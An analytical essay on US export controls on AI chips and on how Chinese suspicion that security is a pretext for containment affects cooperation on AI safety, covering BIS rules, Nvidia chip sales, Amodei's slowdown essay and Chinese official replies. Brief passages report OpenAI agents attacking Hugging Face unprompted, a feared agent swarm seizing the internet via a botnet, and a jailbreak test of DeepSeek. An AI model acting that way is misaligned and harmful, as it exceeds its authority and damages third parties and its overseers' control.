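# How Suspicion of American Motives for AI Restrictions Affects China's Willingness to Cooperate on AI Safety

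## Which AI restrictions are at issue, and why are they suspected?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to advanced artificial intelligence. The restrictions first covered the chips that train and run AI models and the machines that make those chips, and later extended to rented computing power and some of the models themselves. Washington cites national security. Chinese officials say that this is a pretext and that the United States wants to hold back a rival. Both governments also say they want to cooperate against the dangers of AI, but if Beijing sees American talk of danger as a competitive manoeuvre, it has less reason to act on a true warning. It is easier to show that this suspicion exists than that it has made China less willing to cooperate.

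On Monday 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes American export rules, released a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. On Tuesday, according to ChinaTechNews' *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026), Beijing called national security a pretext for interfering in the technology trade, and the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused Washington of stretching the meaning of the term. On Thursday the rule took effect, and Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Chinese account of their meeting, as summarised in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI. It did not mention AI chips, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. These events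 don't show whether the charge of pretext is routine and Beijing cooperates wherever it sees a gain, or whether Beijing means the charge and the pledge is a summit formality.

### Pretext, perceived pretext and mixed motives

A pretext is a stated reason that does not actually drive a measure. By a simple test, the military reason for restricting advanced chips is a pretext if the United States would have restricted them even if China's army could not use them, and real otherwise. Nobody can run this test on a government, and even as a thought experiment it can mislead when concern about danger and the wish to stay ahead both drive the measure. If either motive would be enough alone, the restriction would survive without the danger, so the military reason would count as a pretext even if the officials who wrote the rule sincerely feared the danger. Neither motive may be enough alone, as when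 one department cares about missiles, another cares about market share, and the rule needs the consent of both. The military reason would then count as real, although the rule also depended on the commercial motive.

The two motives also overlap. If the danger is a Chinese army with better AI than the American one, the United States counters that danger by staying ahead, so it makes little sense to ask which motive drives the rule. The two can be told apart only in particular cases, such as a limit on something with no military use or a waiver for something that officials had called dangerous.

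Observers therefore infer the motive from American conduct. An action is evidence that the United States wants to stay ahead, rather than that it is concerned about danger, only to the extent that the action is more likely under the first motive than the second. A ban on selling China the best chips is about equally likely under both, so the ban by itself is almost no evidence for either. Exemptions, prices and thresholds are better evidence.

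Perceived pretext is a rival's belief, true or false, that a stated reason is a pretext. Beijing cannot observe American deliberations, so it acts on what it believes about them. A Chinese official who mistakes a sincere warning about a dangerous model for a trick will dismiss it as readily as a real trick. Washington's options still depend on whether the belief is true. Disclosure can in principle correct a false belief, but it would confirm a true one, and then only a change of policy would help.

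The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. *Guojia anquan* is national security, *shipin anquan* is food safety, and *rengong zhineng anquan* can mean either AI safety or AI security. English-speaking specialists usually use "safety" for accidents and loss of control, and "security" for hostile acts. In Chinese, an official who restricts chips and a researcher who warns of uncontrollable systems use the same word. Chinese writers can specify which sense they mean, but doubt about one kind of *anquan* claim can easily spread to the other.

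### The restrictions and the reasons officials gave

BIS announced the first chip rule on 7 October 2022 in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The rule put advanced computing chips on the control list and required licences for goods bound for Chinese supercomputers. It also required licences to supply plants in China that made logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometres or less, or flash memory of 128 layers or more. Licence applications for Chinese-owned plants faced a presumption of denial. Americans also needed permission to help any of these plants.

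BIS's stated reasons in that announcement were that China uses these chips to produce advanced military systems, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military decisions, and to commit human rights abuses. BIS did not claim that an AI system might fail or escape control, so its reasons concerned security rather than safety, as English uses those words.

BIS then revised the controls twice. In October 2023 it adjusted the performance thresholds and said the controls would then keep China from chips "critical for military advantage". In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. Holland & Knight (2024), a law firm, described the purpose of the December revision as reducing the risk that American technology would help China make advanced chips with military uses. *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*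 (2024), from the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, describes the rules more bluntly as aimed at "delaying China's development of advanced AI" and impairing its chip industry. That aim is close to what Chinese officials mean by containment (遏制), the charge that Washington wants to stop China's development as such. But the summary also gives BIS's reason, which is that both areas pose a substantial risk to American national security.

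By then a gap had opened. The 2023 rule barred exports to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China but did not say whether renting out a chip's computing power counted, and Chinese companies rented it. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips. The Biden administration's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or Diffusion Rule, of January 2025 would have extended chip licensing to most of the world, but the Trump administration dropped it that May before enforcing it. The November 2026 rule instead closes the gap by requiring a licence for chips bound for any data centre in the world that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets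 Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's calculation that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips.

| Date | Measure | Reason officials gave |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First chip rule: advanced chips, supercomputers, chipmaking equipment | China uses the chips for weapons, faster military decisions and human rights abuses |
| October 2023 | First revision: new performance thresholds, longer control list | Keeping from China chips "critical for military advantage" |
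| December 2024 | Second revision: high-bandwidth memory, more equipment, more Chinese companies | Keeping American technology out of advanced Chinese chips with military uses |
| January 2025 | Diffusion Rule: chip licences for most of the world | Possible military uses, and diversion to China through third countries |
| April 2025 | Stop on exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China | Risk of use in Chinese supercomputers |
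| May 2025 | Withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule | Burden on American firms and harm to relations with other countries |
| July–August 2025 | H20 sales allowed again, with 15% of revenue for the government | Keeping Chinese developers dependent on American technology |
| December 2025–January 2026 | H200 sales allowed case by case, with a 25% charge | Strengthening the American technology ecosystem under controlled conditions |
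| November 2026 | Remote-access rule for data centres | Stopping Chinese companies from getting round the chip controls abroad |

The US government justified tightening the restrictions in this list on security grounds and loosening them on commercial or diplomatic grounds. A sympathetic reader will see a government trading one legitimate interest against another, while a suspicious one will notice that it sets security aside whenever it can gain something else.

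In June 2026, a suspension cut off foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two new models from the American AI company Anthropic. It applied to citizens of allied countries as well as Chinese citizens. That breadth fits a fear of misuse or leakage better than an effort to target China, though a wish to keep an advantage at home would also explain it.

American companies have also accused Chinese laboratories of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A laboratory sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers, so it gains some of the strong model's ability without paying for the research behind it. In its May policy paper *2028* (2026), Anthropic named "large-scale distillation attacks" and loopholes in the chip rules as ways in which Chinese laboratories stay close to the American frontier, and it asked the government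 to disrupt the attacks. Anthropic connects the charge to national security, but the charge itself is about taking a competitor's work, and Anthropic sells models in competition with the firms it accuses. The accusation may be accurate, but it is still a competitive complaint, and Beijing can treat it as one without suspecting a hidden motive.

### What American officials said they wanted

Three weeks before the first chip rule, President Biden's national security adviser gave a speech that critics of American policy still cite. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said the United States was abandoning its "sliding scale" approach of staying only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. For foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". He also argued that the sanctions on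 Russia had shown that export controls could be used not only preventively but also to impose costs on adversaries and, over time, wear down their battlefield capabilities.

A government worried about a particular danger can restrict only the capabilities above the level where that danger begins, but one that wants the largest possible lead has to move the limit whenever its rival advances. Sullivan's speech is good evidence that the wish to stay ahead was among the motives in 2022. It is much weaker evidence that the security reason was false, because he gave military modernisation as one ground for caring about computing. A Chinese reader may be more troubled by how broadly he used "national security". He called leadership in three families of technology, including clean energy, a national security imperative, and his case for clean energy rested partly on jobs and growth. If the term includes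 economic leadership, Sullivan was hiding nothing and the charge of pretext in the strict sense fails, but an assurance that a measure is "only" about security means less. Within weeks, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN ran a column by Lamb (2022) that tied the speech to a "Cold War mentality".

The October 2022 announcement shows a milder form of the same mixture. In it, Commerce official Thea Kendler mentioned China's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030, then surveillance and military modernisation, and finally American technological leadership.

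In an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Sullivan has since described the Biden policy as an attempt to "compete like hell" while keeping the competition from becoming a conflict. The Trump administration took up the language of winning more openly, titling its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*. A month earlier, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, had testified at a House hearing with "the AI Arms Race" in its title. Governments use such slogans to sell almost anything to voters, but the slogans also reach Beijing.

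Sullivan's phrase was still in use after he left office. Tarun Chhabra was senior director for technology on the National Security Council staff in September 2022, according to the participant list in Brookings' *Global China* (2022). By December 2025 he was head of national security at Anthropic, and his written testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), recommended policies to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in AI and in the scientific and manufacturing fields it might transform. He was speaking for a company rather than the government by then, so the testimony is not direct evidence of official motives.

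Anthropic is one of the firms that warn most about dangerous AI, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in a September 2026 essay for the industry to pace its advance. The company's May 2026 paper argues that the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that talks with China on AI safety have the best prospects when the American lead is large. Anthropic says a neck-and-neck race would push laboratories on both sides to release models before testing them properly. The argument may be right, but it openly ties the success of safety talks to American primacy, which Chinese officials may already suspect is the purpose of safety talk.

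### Selling the chips

Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips are the hardest cases for the view that danger alone drives the restrictions. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, keeping it below the earlier thresholds. The chip is useful mainly for inference, which means running models after they are trained. The Trump administration stopped its export in April 2025. According to *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a Cairo Review essay that opposes the controls, officials saw the chip as the last hardware chokepoint. The administration reversed the decision in July, and in August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from the reopened sales. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said on television that the United States wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology and would withhold its best chips.

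Beijing did not welcome the offer. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about alleged backdoors in the H20, and officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying it.

The H200 followed a similar course on a larger scale. After meeting Xi, Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell this considerably stronger chip to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that BIS attached in January 2026. Shipments to China could not exceed half of what Nvidia sold to American customers for use in the United States, and could not reduce American supply. Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers, and independent testers in the United States had to check the chips. The government would receive 25%, which the *Financial Express* calls a tariff and Cybernews' *An empty building in China just got approved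 to buy Nvidia chips* calls a contribution from revenue. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and the arrangement sent them through the United States so that the government could collect the money.

Kessler defended the sales as a way of strengthening "the American technology ecosystem". Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied for months, arguing that shutting out American chipmakers would help their Chinese competitors. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler pressed his staff to speed up approvals. Cybernews, citing the *New York Times*, reported that the department cleared buyers with ties to firms under national-security restrictions, including a company whose registered address was an empty building.

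Beijing then held up the chips. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August, China let in a limited number for ByteDance and Tencent, but most of each company's allowance under its American licence (up to 100,000 chips apiece) had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for permission to enter the mainland. On 17 November, Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping the licensed chips. It had sold $2.4 billion worth of them and related products to Chinese customers in the previous quarter.

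If officials believed that the H200 would give China's military a dangerous capability, sending 25% of the price to the Treasury did nothing to reduce the danger, and if they did not believe it, the earlier ban on that chip needs another explanation. The sequence of decisions is also awkward for the security rationale. In April 2025 the administration stopped sales of the weaker H20 on security grounds, and eight months later it agreed to sell the stronger H200. A defender can say that the frontier had moved in the meantime, so the H200 was no longer as dangerous, and that Chinese dependence on American hardware is itself a security gain. Trump suggested a similar argument about the frontier in November 2026, when he told Fox News that Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips might go to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the best. This is the sliding scale that Sullivan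 had renounced. It bases the limit on the gap between the two countries instead of on what a chip can do, which suggests a wish to stay ahead, though a military balance also depends on that gap.

However, the H200 sales do not fit containment well. A government trying to stop China's development itself would not clear Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 of the chips, the figure Reuters reported. Money and market share explain these decisions better than danger or containment.

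Washington twice lifted a restriction on chip sales, and both times Chinese officials told their companies to hold back from buying. China was already steering its companies towards domestic processors, so it had reason to refuse foreign chips however honest the seller. Refusal also fits a real fear of dependence, which Lutnick's remark about addiction did nothing to calm. Chhabra, arguing against the sales, told senators that the only addiction the Chinese Communist Party accepts is that of other countries to Chinese technology. The episode counts against the simple view that American restrictions cause Chinese distrust and American concessions would end it.

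### Evidence that the security reason is real

Some documentary evidence supports the concern about military use. Anthropic's paper cites Chinese military procurement of DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support offensive cyber operations. The Cairo Review essay says the companies building China's best models are civilian, with little or no link to the army. These claims could both be true, because DeepSeek releases its models openly and an army can use them whatever the company's connections. Chip restrictions based only on a company's identity would not account for this. On cyber operations, Anthropic also cites its own Mythos Preview, which could find and chain software vulnerabilities without human help. The company argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government would have had first use of it against American infrastructure.

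The same paper cites a test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body. Under a common jailbreaking technique, a prompt designed to defeat a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for American reference models. This is a genuine and serious safety claim, but it has little to do with export controls, because denying DeepSeek chips does not make the model it has already released any safer. The evidence on military and cyber use shows that an official could sincerely hold the stated reason, but it cannot show that this reason, rather than the wish to lead, was decisive.

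The restrictions are also expensive for chipmakers. The Cairo Review essay puts the disruption to the industry in the hundreds of billions of dollars and lists Nvidia, AMD, Intel, ASML and Samsung among the losers. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November 2026 rule might reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, replied that demand elsewhere would leave revenue unaffected. A government using security as a pretext for protecting its chipmakers would be unlikely to cost them so many sales. The losses are therefore evidence against ordinary protectionism, but not against containment, because a state that wanted to slow a rival would accept such losses too. Some American firms also benefit, since companies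 that sell AI models gain when their Chinese competitors are short of computing power.

The rules' reach into friendly countries also doesn't show which motive lies behind them, because anyone seriously trying to keep chips from either the Chinese army or Chinese business would have to close such routes. The 2022 controls pulled in Japan and the Netherlands, which both make chipmaking equipment and, according to the Cairo Review, were unwilling. The November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil because of a high risk of diversion. This five-country requirement does point slightly towards a commercial motive, since it exempts companies with headquarters in the United States that meet reporting duties. The exemption favours those companies, but it also has a security reason, since Washington can police its own firms more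 easily.

What the rules leave unrestricted is more informative about American motives. The November 2026 rule does not restrict Chinese use of rented chips below its threshold, and it exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what a shopping or video app shows its users. Because these systems are one of the most profitable uses of AI in the Chinese economy, exempting them makes more sense if the policy targets military and frontier capabilities than if it aims to stop China's development as such. The exemption is modest and may partly result from lobbying, but it is one of the few pieces of evidence that clearly favor one motive over the other. The 2022 limit on flash memory is evidence for the broader aim, since that kind of memory is used in phones and laptops as well as servers.

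Disagreement inside the American government complicates the question of motive. BIS (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule and directed its issue. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets that wording as a sign of a split between agencies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained a week earlier of delays at the Commerce Department. When reporters asked Trump about the divisions, he said that he did not think one would want to insult China just before a visit. A restriction that can be delayed for a summit is plainly open to bargaining, whatever its original purpose, and the officials who wanted it sooner may have had different reasons from those who held it up. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told NDTV that Chinese officials see the divisions within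 the administration as the source of the latest curbs, and that this gives them reason to protect the relationship with Trump himself.

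## How do Chinese officials and state media describe American AI restrictions?

Chinese officials usually respond to American chip rules with claims about American motives, and say less about how an army could use a particular chip. Different ministries repeat a few phrases almost word for word. The phrases sound alike in translation, but officials use them to make different accusations, and an American government would have to do different things to answer each one.

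### The official vocabulary

The day after BIS announced the first chip rule in October 2022, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said Washington was abusing export controls to keep its "sci-tech hegemony". Hegemony (霸权) is the Communist Party's long-standing term for one state's domination of others, and officials apply it to the American military, the dollar and American technology.

Chinese officials also make a narrower complaint, about "overstretching the concept of national security" (泛化国家安全概念). The Foreign Ministry made it after Vice President J.D. Vance warned an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 about partnerships with "authoritarian regimes". According to Trend's *Čína sa ohradila voči politizácii technológií a obchodu*, a Slovak report, the ministry's spokesperson said China attached great importance to AI safety and opposed drawing lines by ideology, overstretching national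 security and politicising trade and technology. Guo Jiakun repeated the complaint about overstretching when BIS issued the remote-access rule in November 2026.

When Chinese officials accuse Washington of overstretching the concept of national security, they imply that the concept has a proper use. China has export controls of its own, so its officials could hardly claim that security never justifies restricting trade. They object to the scope of the American restrictions, and Washington could in principle address this by limiting a rule to goods with clear military uses. BIS did this to a small extent in November when it exempted recommender systems, but Guo still complained.

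Containment (遏制) is a more serious charge. The word recalls the American policy of blocking the spread of Soviet power during the Cold War. In March 2023, Xi Jinping told business delegates to a political advisory body that Western countries led by the United States had pursued "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. Narrowing a rule would not answer this charge, because someone who believes it will expect Washington to widen the rule again as soon as China catches up.

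Chinese officials took the phrase "small yard, high fence" (小院高墙) from the Americans. Jake Sullivan used it in an April 2023 speech to reassure listeners that the United States would guard only a few technologies, though strictly. Chinese officials use it to condemn the restrictions, emphasizing the high fence rather than the small yard. They often pair it with "decoupling and breaking chains" (脱钩断链), meaning the deliberate separation of two economies. They also have a fair point about the size of the yard, which grew from advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in 2022 to include high-bandwidth memory in 2024 and rented computing power in 2026.

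Chinese officials often make several accusations in a single sentence, so it is hard to know which they would drop if Washington changed its conduct. The Commerce Ministry responded to the US chip rules of December 2024 by accusing Washington of overstretching national security, abusing export controls and "unilateral bullying". Trade negotiators could address the first two complaints, but it isn't clear what would resolve the third.

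### The charge in China's proposals for governing AI

Beijing has also included this complaint in its proposals for global AI governance. Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, the day after BIS released its first revision of the chip rules. The initiative states that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, have an equal right to develop and use AI. It opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI, and the use of technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt the supply chain. It does not name the United States, but no other government was blocking exports of AI chips on that scale.

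In the Initiative, Beijing criticized the restrictions and also asked governments to keep AI always under human control and to build systems that people can review, monitor and trace. Chinese diplomats can therefore treat equal access to chips as part of good governance. If they do, a safety agreement that does not address the restrictions will look incomplete to them. However, the Initiative does not make the safety commitments conditional on access.

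Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai in July 2025 and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. In his speech, he warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies and listed the short supply of chips among the obstacles. Xi Jinping has since called for a governance framework among the countries of the Global South, according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story published by KPBS. He has also presented China as a pioneer of open-source AI. Chinese companies give away many of their best models while the leading American companies sell access to theirs, so Beijing can contrast Chinese openness with American restrictions.

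Chinese diplomats adjust the message to the audience. Liu Pengyu, spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, emphasised cooperation, saying that AI carried unpredictable risks and that China was ready to work with all sides, according to Newsinfo's *Машины думают быстрее людей*, a Russian report. Zhang Hanhui, the ambassador in Moscow, was harsher in a column for the Russian news agency TASS, which Inc. Russia summarised. He wrote that the interests of capital largely determine how AI develops in the United States, and that Washington had left AI uncontrolled to keep its dominance. He cited the driver who used ChatGPT to help plan a car explosion outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025.

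Zhang thus blamed the American wish for dominance for too little restriction of American companies, while the ministries blame it for too much restriction of Chinese ones. The complaints are compatible, because a state seeking dominance would do both. But an official who explains both by one motive needs very little evidence to add a third case. A general call for AI companies to slow down should have been harder to explain this way, because it would also hold back American companies.

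Some state media were already explaining American warnings this way months before Amodei made such a call in September. In June 2026 the Japanese edition of the *People's Daily* website published 人民網's *「中国AI脅威論」はこれまでの「中国脅威論」の焼き直しにすぎない* (2026), whose title dismisses the "China AI threat" as a rehash of the older "China threat" theory. The article opens with a report in the American magazine *Wired* that a group called Build American AI had paid influencers well to spread the idea on TikTok and other platforms. Readers have reason to doubt a warning spread by paid campaigners, although it may still be true.

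### What Amodei's essay asked for

On 12 September 2026, the head of Anthropic combined a proposal to slow AI down with a set of measures against China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and he believed this had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. He was also alarmed that OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

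By "pacing", Amodei did not mean a halt. Companies would keep training models but would take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm it. His plan had three steps:

1. Every leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
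3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible and as far as they can verify compliance.

*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, describes four levels of ambition for China in the third step. The lowest is a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons, the third is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and the highest is a full pause.

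Amodei also asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He wanted the government to act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres in other countries. He called for a crackdown on distillation and for AI companies to protect their models' weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run the model. He expected these measures to slow China enough to widen the American lead "significantly over the next 3-5 years", a passage that People's Daily Online quotes in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

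Amodei's argument for combining the two proposals is that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will overtake them. If the lead is eight months, for example, the Americans can spend up to eight extra months on safety before they lose first place. If chip restrictions stretch the lead to eighteen months, they can spend eighteen. Amodei therefore wanted to keep the lead "as large as possible". Qian quotes the main passages in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. On this argument, a chip ban serves safety even if the chips are harmless, because it gives American companies more time.

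The argument works only if the leader spends the extra months on safety, which no chip rule requires. Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, heard the argument from several people in Washington and asked how far ahead would be far enough. Nobody had a clear answer. Qian concluded that in practice a larger lead is always better, and that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against slowing down. A less sympathetic Chinese official can reach the same conclusion, because the restrictions would take effect at once while the slowdown would depend on a lead that nobody has defined.

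An agreement with China would provide the same time without requiring a lead, since neither side would have to fear that the other was racing ahead. Amodei's third step is meant to produce such an agreement, but he warned that some of the steps might be much harder than others. The *New Indian Express* columnist counted three paragraphs on chips in his essay and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

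Anthropic had also asked for the restrictions before it asked for the slowdown. In July it urged Washington to tighten export controls because Chinese rivals were closing the gap through distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*), as it had in its May policy paper. The wish for a slowdown is therefore unlikely to have produced the request for restrictions. In Anthropic's favour, the May paper already argued that a large lead would make safety work and safety talks easier, so the company did not invent that link for the essay.

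Amodei kept his position despite Chinese objections. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) restated the third step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He also welcomed the incident channel that Washington and Beijing had agreed on in September.

### The Chinese replies

The *Global Times*, a nationalist tabloid under the *People's Daily*, responded to Amodei's essay with an editorial on Sunday 13 September. Its editors conceded that the essay looked like a rational statement about safety, but they called it a "Cold War playbook" and accused Amodei of a "hidden agenda". ABC Color's Spanish-language report, *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026), gives their argument in most detail. The editors wrote that Amodei had told democracies not to be naive about China, and that he wanted to strangle Chinese development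 first and negotiate a slowdown afterwards. They said his agenda included the ban on chips and equipment, the crackdown on distillation and the protection of weights. They said its real purpose was "to attempt to curb China's AI development" (quoted in NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*) and to shut China out of global AI governance.

Parts of this are accurate. Amodei did want to slow China, but he said so in writing, so "hidden agenda" is wrong. The charge that he would exclude China from governance doesn't fit a plan whose last step is an agreement with China. "Strangle first, negotiate later" is more accurate. Amodei said the steps need not come strictly in order, but Washington could impose the chip measures alone and immediately, whereas an agreement needs Beijing's consent and might never come.

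The editors also objected on safety grounds, warning that leaving China out would raise the cost of trial and error in AI development and the risk of losing control of it. They thus accepted loss of control as a real danger and used it as an argument against the restrictions. Restrictions could increase that danger because laboratories cut off from one another might repeat each other's mistakes, and a laboratory short of chips might economise on testing. But a laboratory with fewer chips would also train fewer of the largest models, which are the ones people fear losing control of. Neither the editorial nor Amodei's essay shows which effect is larger.

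On Monday the *Global Times* followed with a news report, which the *People's Daily* website republished. Its reporters counted twelve mentions of China in the essay, and the Chinese experts they interviewed attributed Amodei's position largely to commercial motives, because cheap, open Chinese models threaten Anthropic's business. The reporters also cited a BBC report that quoted the investor Chamath Palihapitiya's complaint that Amodei wanted to concentrate power in Anthropic. Some Americans with no interest in defending China also see AI companies' safety claims as sales talk or an attempt to keep out competitors. Beijing's suspicion of an American company is therefore partly one that Americans share, and an official could hold it without any grievance about export controls.

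The Foreign Ministry's reply that day was milder. Asked about the essay, spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance and that all parties should work together, according to KPBS. In the quoted remarks, he did not accuse Amodei of using a pretext or mention containment. Xi and Trump were due to discuss AI at a meeting ten days later, so the ministry had more reason than a tabloid to keep the subject open.

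The Commerce Ministry was responding to a different American document, an advisory issued in the week before the essay. In it, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models. The ministry called the claims groundless, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry". Stan reports that the ministry also commented on Amodei's essay, but the Associated Press ties the monopoly charge to the advisory. The distinction matters because only the advisory came from the American government. On distillation, the ministry disputed whether the practice is wrong, which is different from disputing whether Washington sincerely objects to it.

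*China Daily*, the state's main English-language newspaper, had already taken up distillation in August. The full headline of its editorial *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026) accuses Washington of blaming China while distilling Chinese models. Even if this charge of hypocrisy is true, Americans could still be right that distillation helps Chinese laboratories catch up.

Chen Yixin, who runs China's main civilian intelligence service as minister of state security, published an article on the same Sunday as the *Global Times* editorial. 14ymedio's *China acusa a EE UU de librar una "guerra fría* reports that Chen called AI a main field of technological competition and a new avenue of "rivalry between great powers". He asked for a "security barrier" around AI, with stronger supervision of data, algorithms, computing infrastructure and applications. KPBS, evidently describing the same article,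 reports that its author accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hinder other countries' innovation. The article came out within about a day of Amodei's essay, so Chen had probably written it earlier and was not responding to Amodei.

Meanwhile, Trump rejected half of what Amodei had asked for. He called the efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China get ahead, and told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins". In the *Global Times*, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) cited Chinese experts who said that the Americans who wanted a slowdown and those who refused one shared the aim of containing China. This is unfair to Amodei, who also wanted limits on his own industry, but it describes fairly well what Washington then did. At the end of September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal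 controls and audits. By November, BIS had turned Amodei's request about foreign data centres into a binding rule, while he was still proposing legislation for a speed limit. BIS had reasons for the rule that did not depend on Amodei's essay, but from Beijing's perspective, the United States had enforced the part of the safety proposal that bound China.

Some Western readers thought Amodei had made a Chinese refusal more likely. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a reader's letter to Singapore's *Straits Times*, Falcucci granted that the case for export controls might be sound, but wrote that it was unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after being called a "grave danger" and "militarily existential". The two governments nevertheless agreed to open the incident channel before the end of September.

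### Does Beijing mean the charge?

A Chinese official may believe that Washington wants to hold China back and may also repeat the accusation because it embarrasses Washington, rallies Chinese companies or helps Beijing demand more in return for a concession. The difference matters for safety because decision-makers in Beijing who believe the accusation may dismiss a true American warning about a dangerous model. If they repeat it only because it is useful, they will listen to the warning in private and denounce it in public, and the accusation does little harm.

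Chinese spokespeople and state editors work from common guidance, so ten officials who use the same phrase to accuse Washington of trying to slow China's rise should count as one observation. The phrases are also old and used on many subjects. ABC Color points out that Beijing answers criticism of its military spending by saying that China threatens nobody and that Washington wants to slow its rise. If officials say this whatever Washington does, their saying it after a chip rule is weak evidence that the rule caused the distrust.

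Chinese conduct is more telling. Beijing discouraged its companies from buying the H20 and kept most of the H200s outside the mainland, so it was not complaining merely to get the chips. The refusals show that Beijing will give up computing power its own companies could use to depend less on the United States, which would be a large sacrifice if its complaints were only propaganda. But they don't show that Beijing believes the United States is trying to contain China, since they also served its effort to build up Chinese chipmakers.

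Chinese officials also make the charge of containment to domestic audiences, which suggests that it is not just a show for foreigners. Xi spoke of containment to a Chinese audience. Chen's article appeared on the official account of the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, and described rivalry between great powers in much the same terms that state media use abroad. Diplomats abroad follow the charge with an invitation to cooperate, whereas Chen followed it with a demand for tighter supervision at home. This suggests that the charge also serves a domestic purpose, since an outside rival helps to justify control. But the article is a public text, and Chen's reasons for writing it may have little to do with what he tells Xi.

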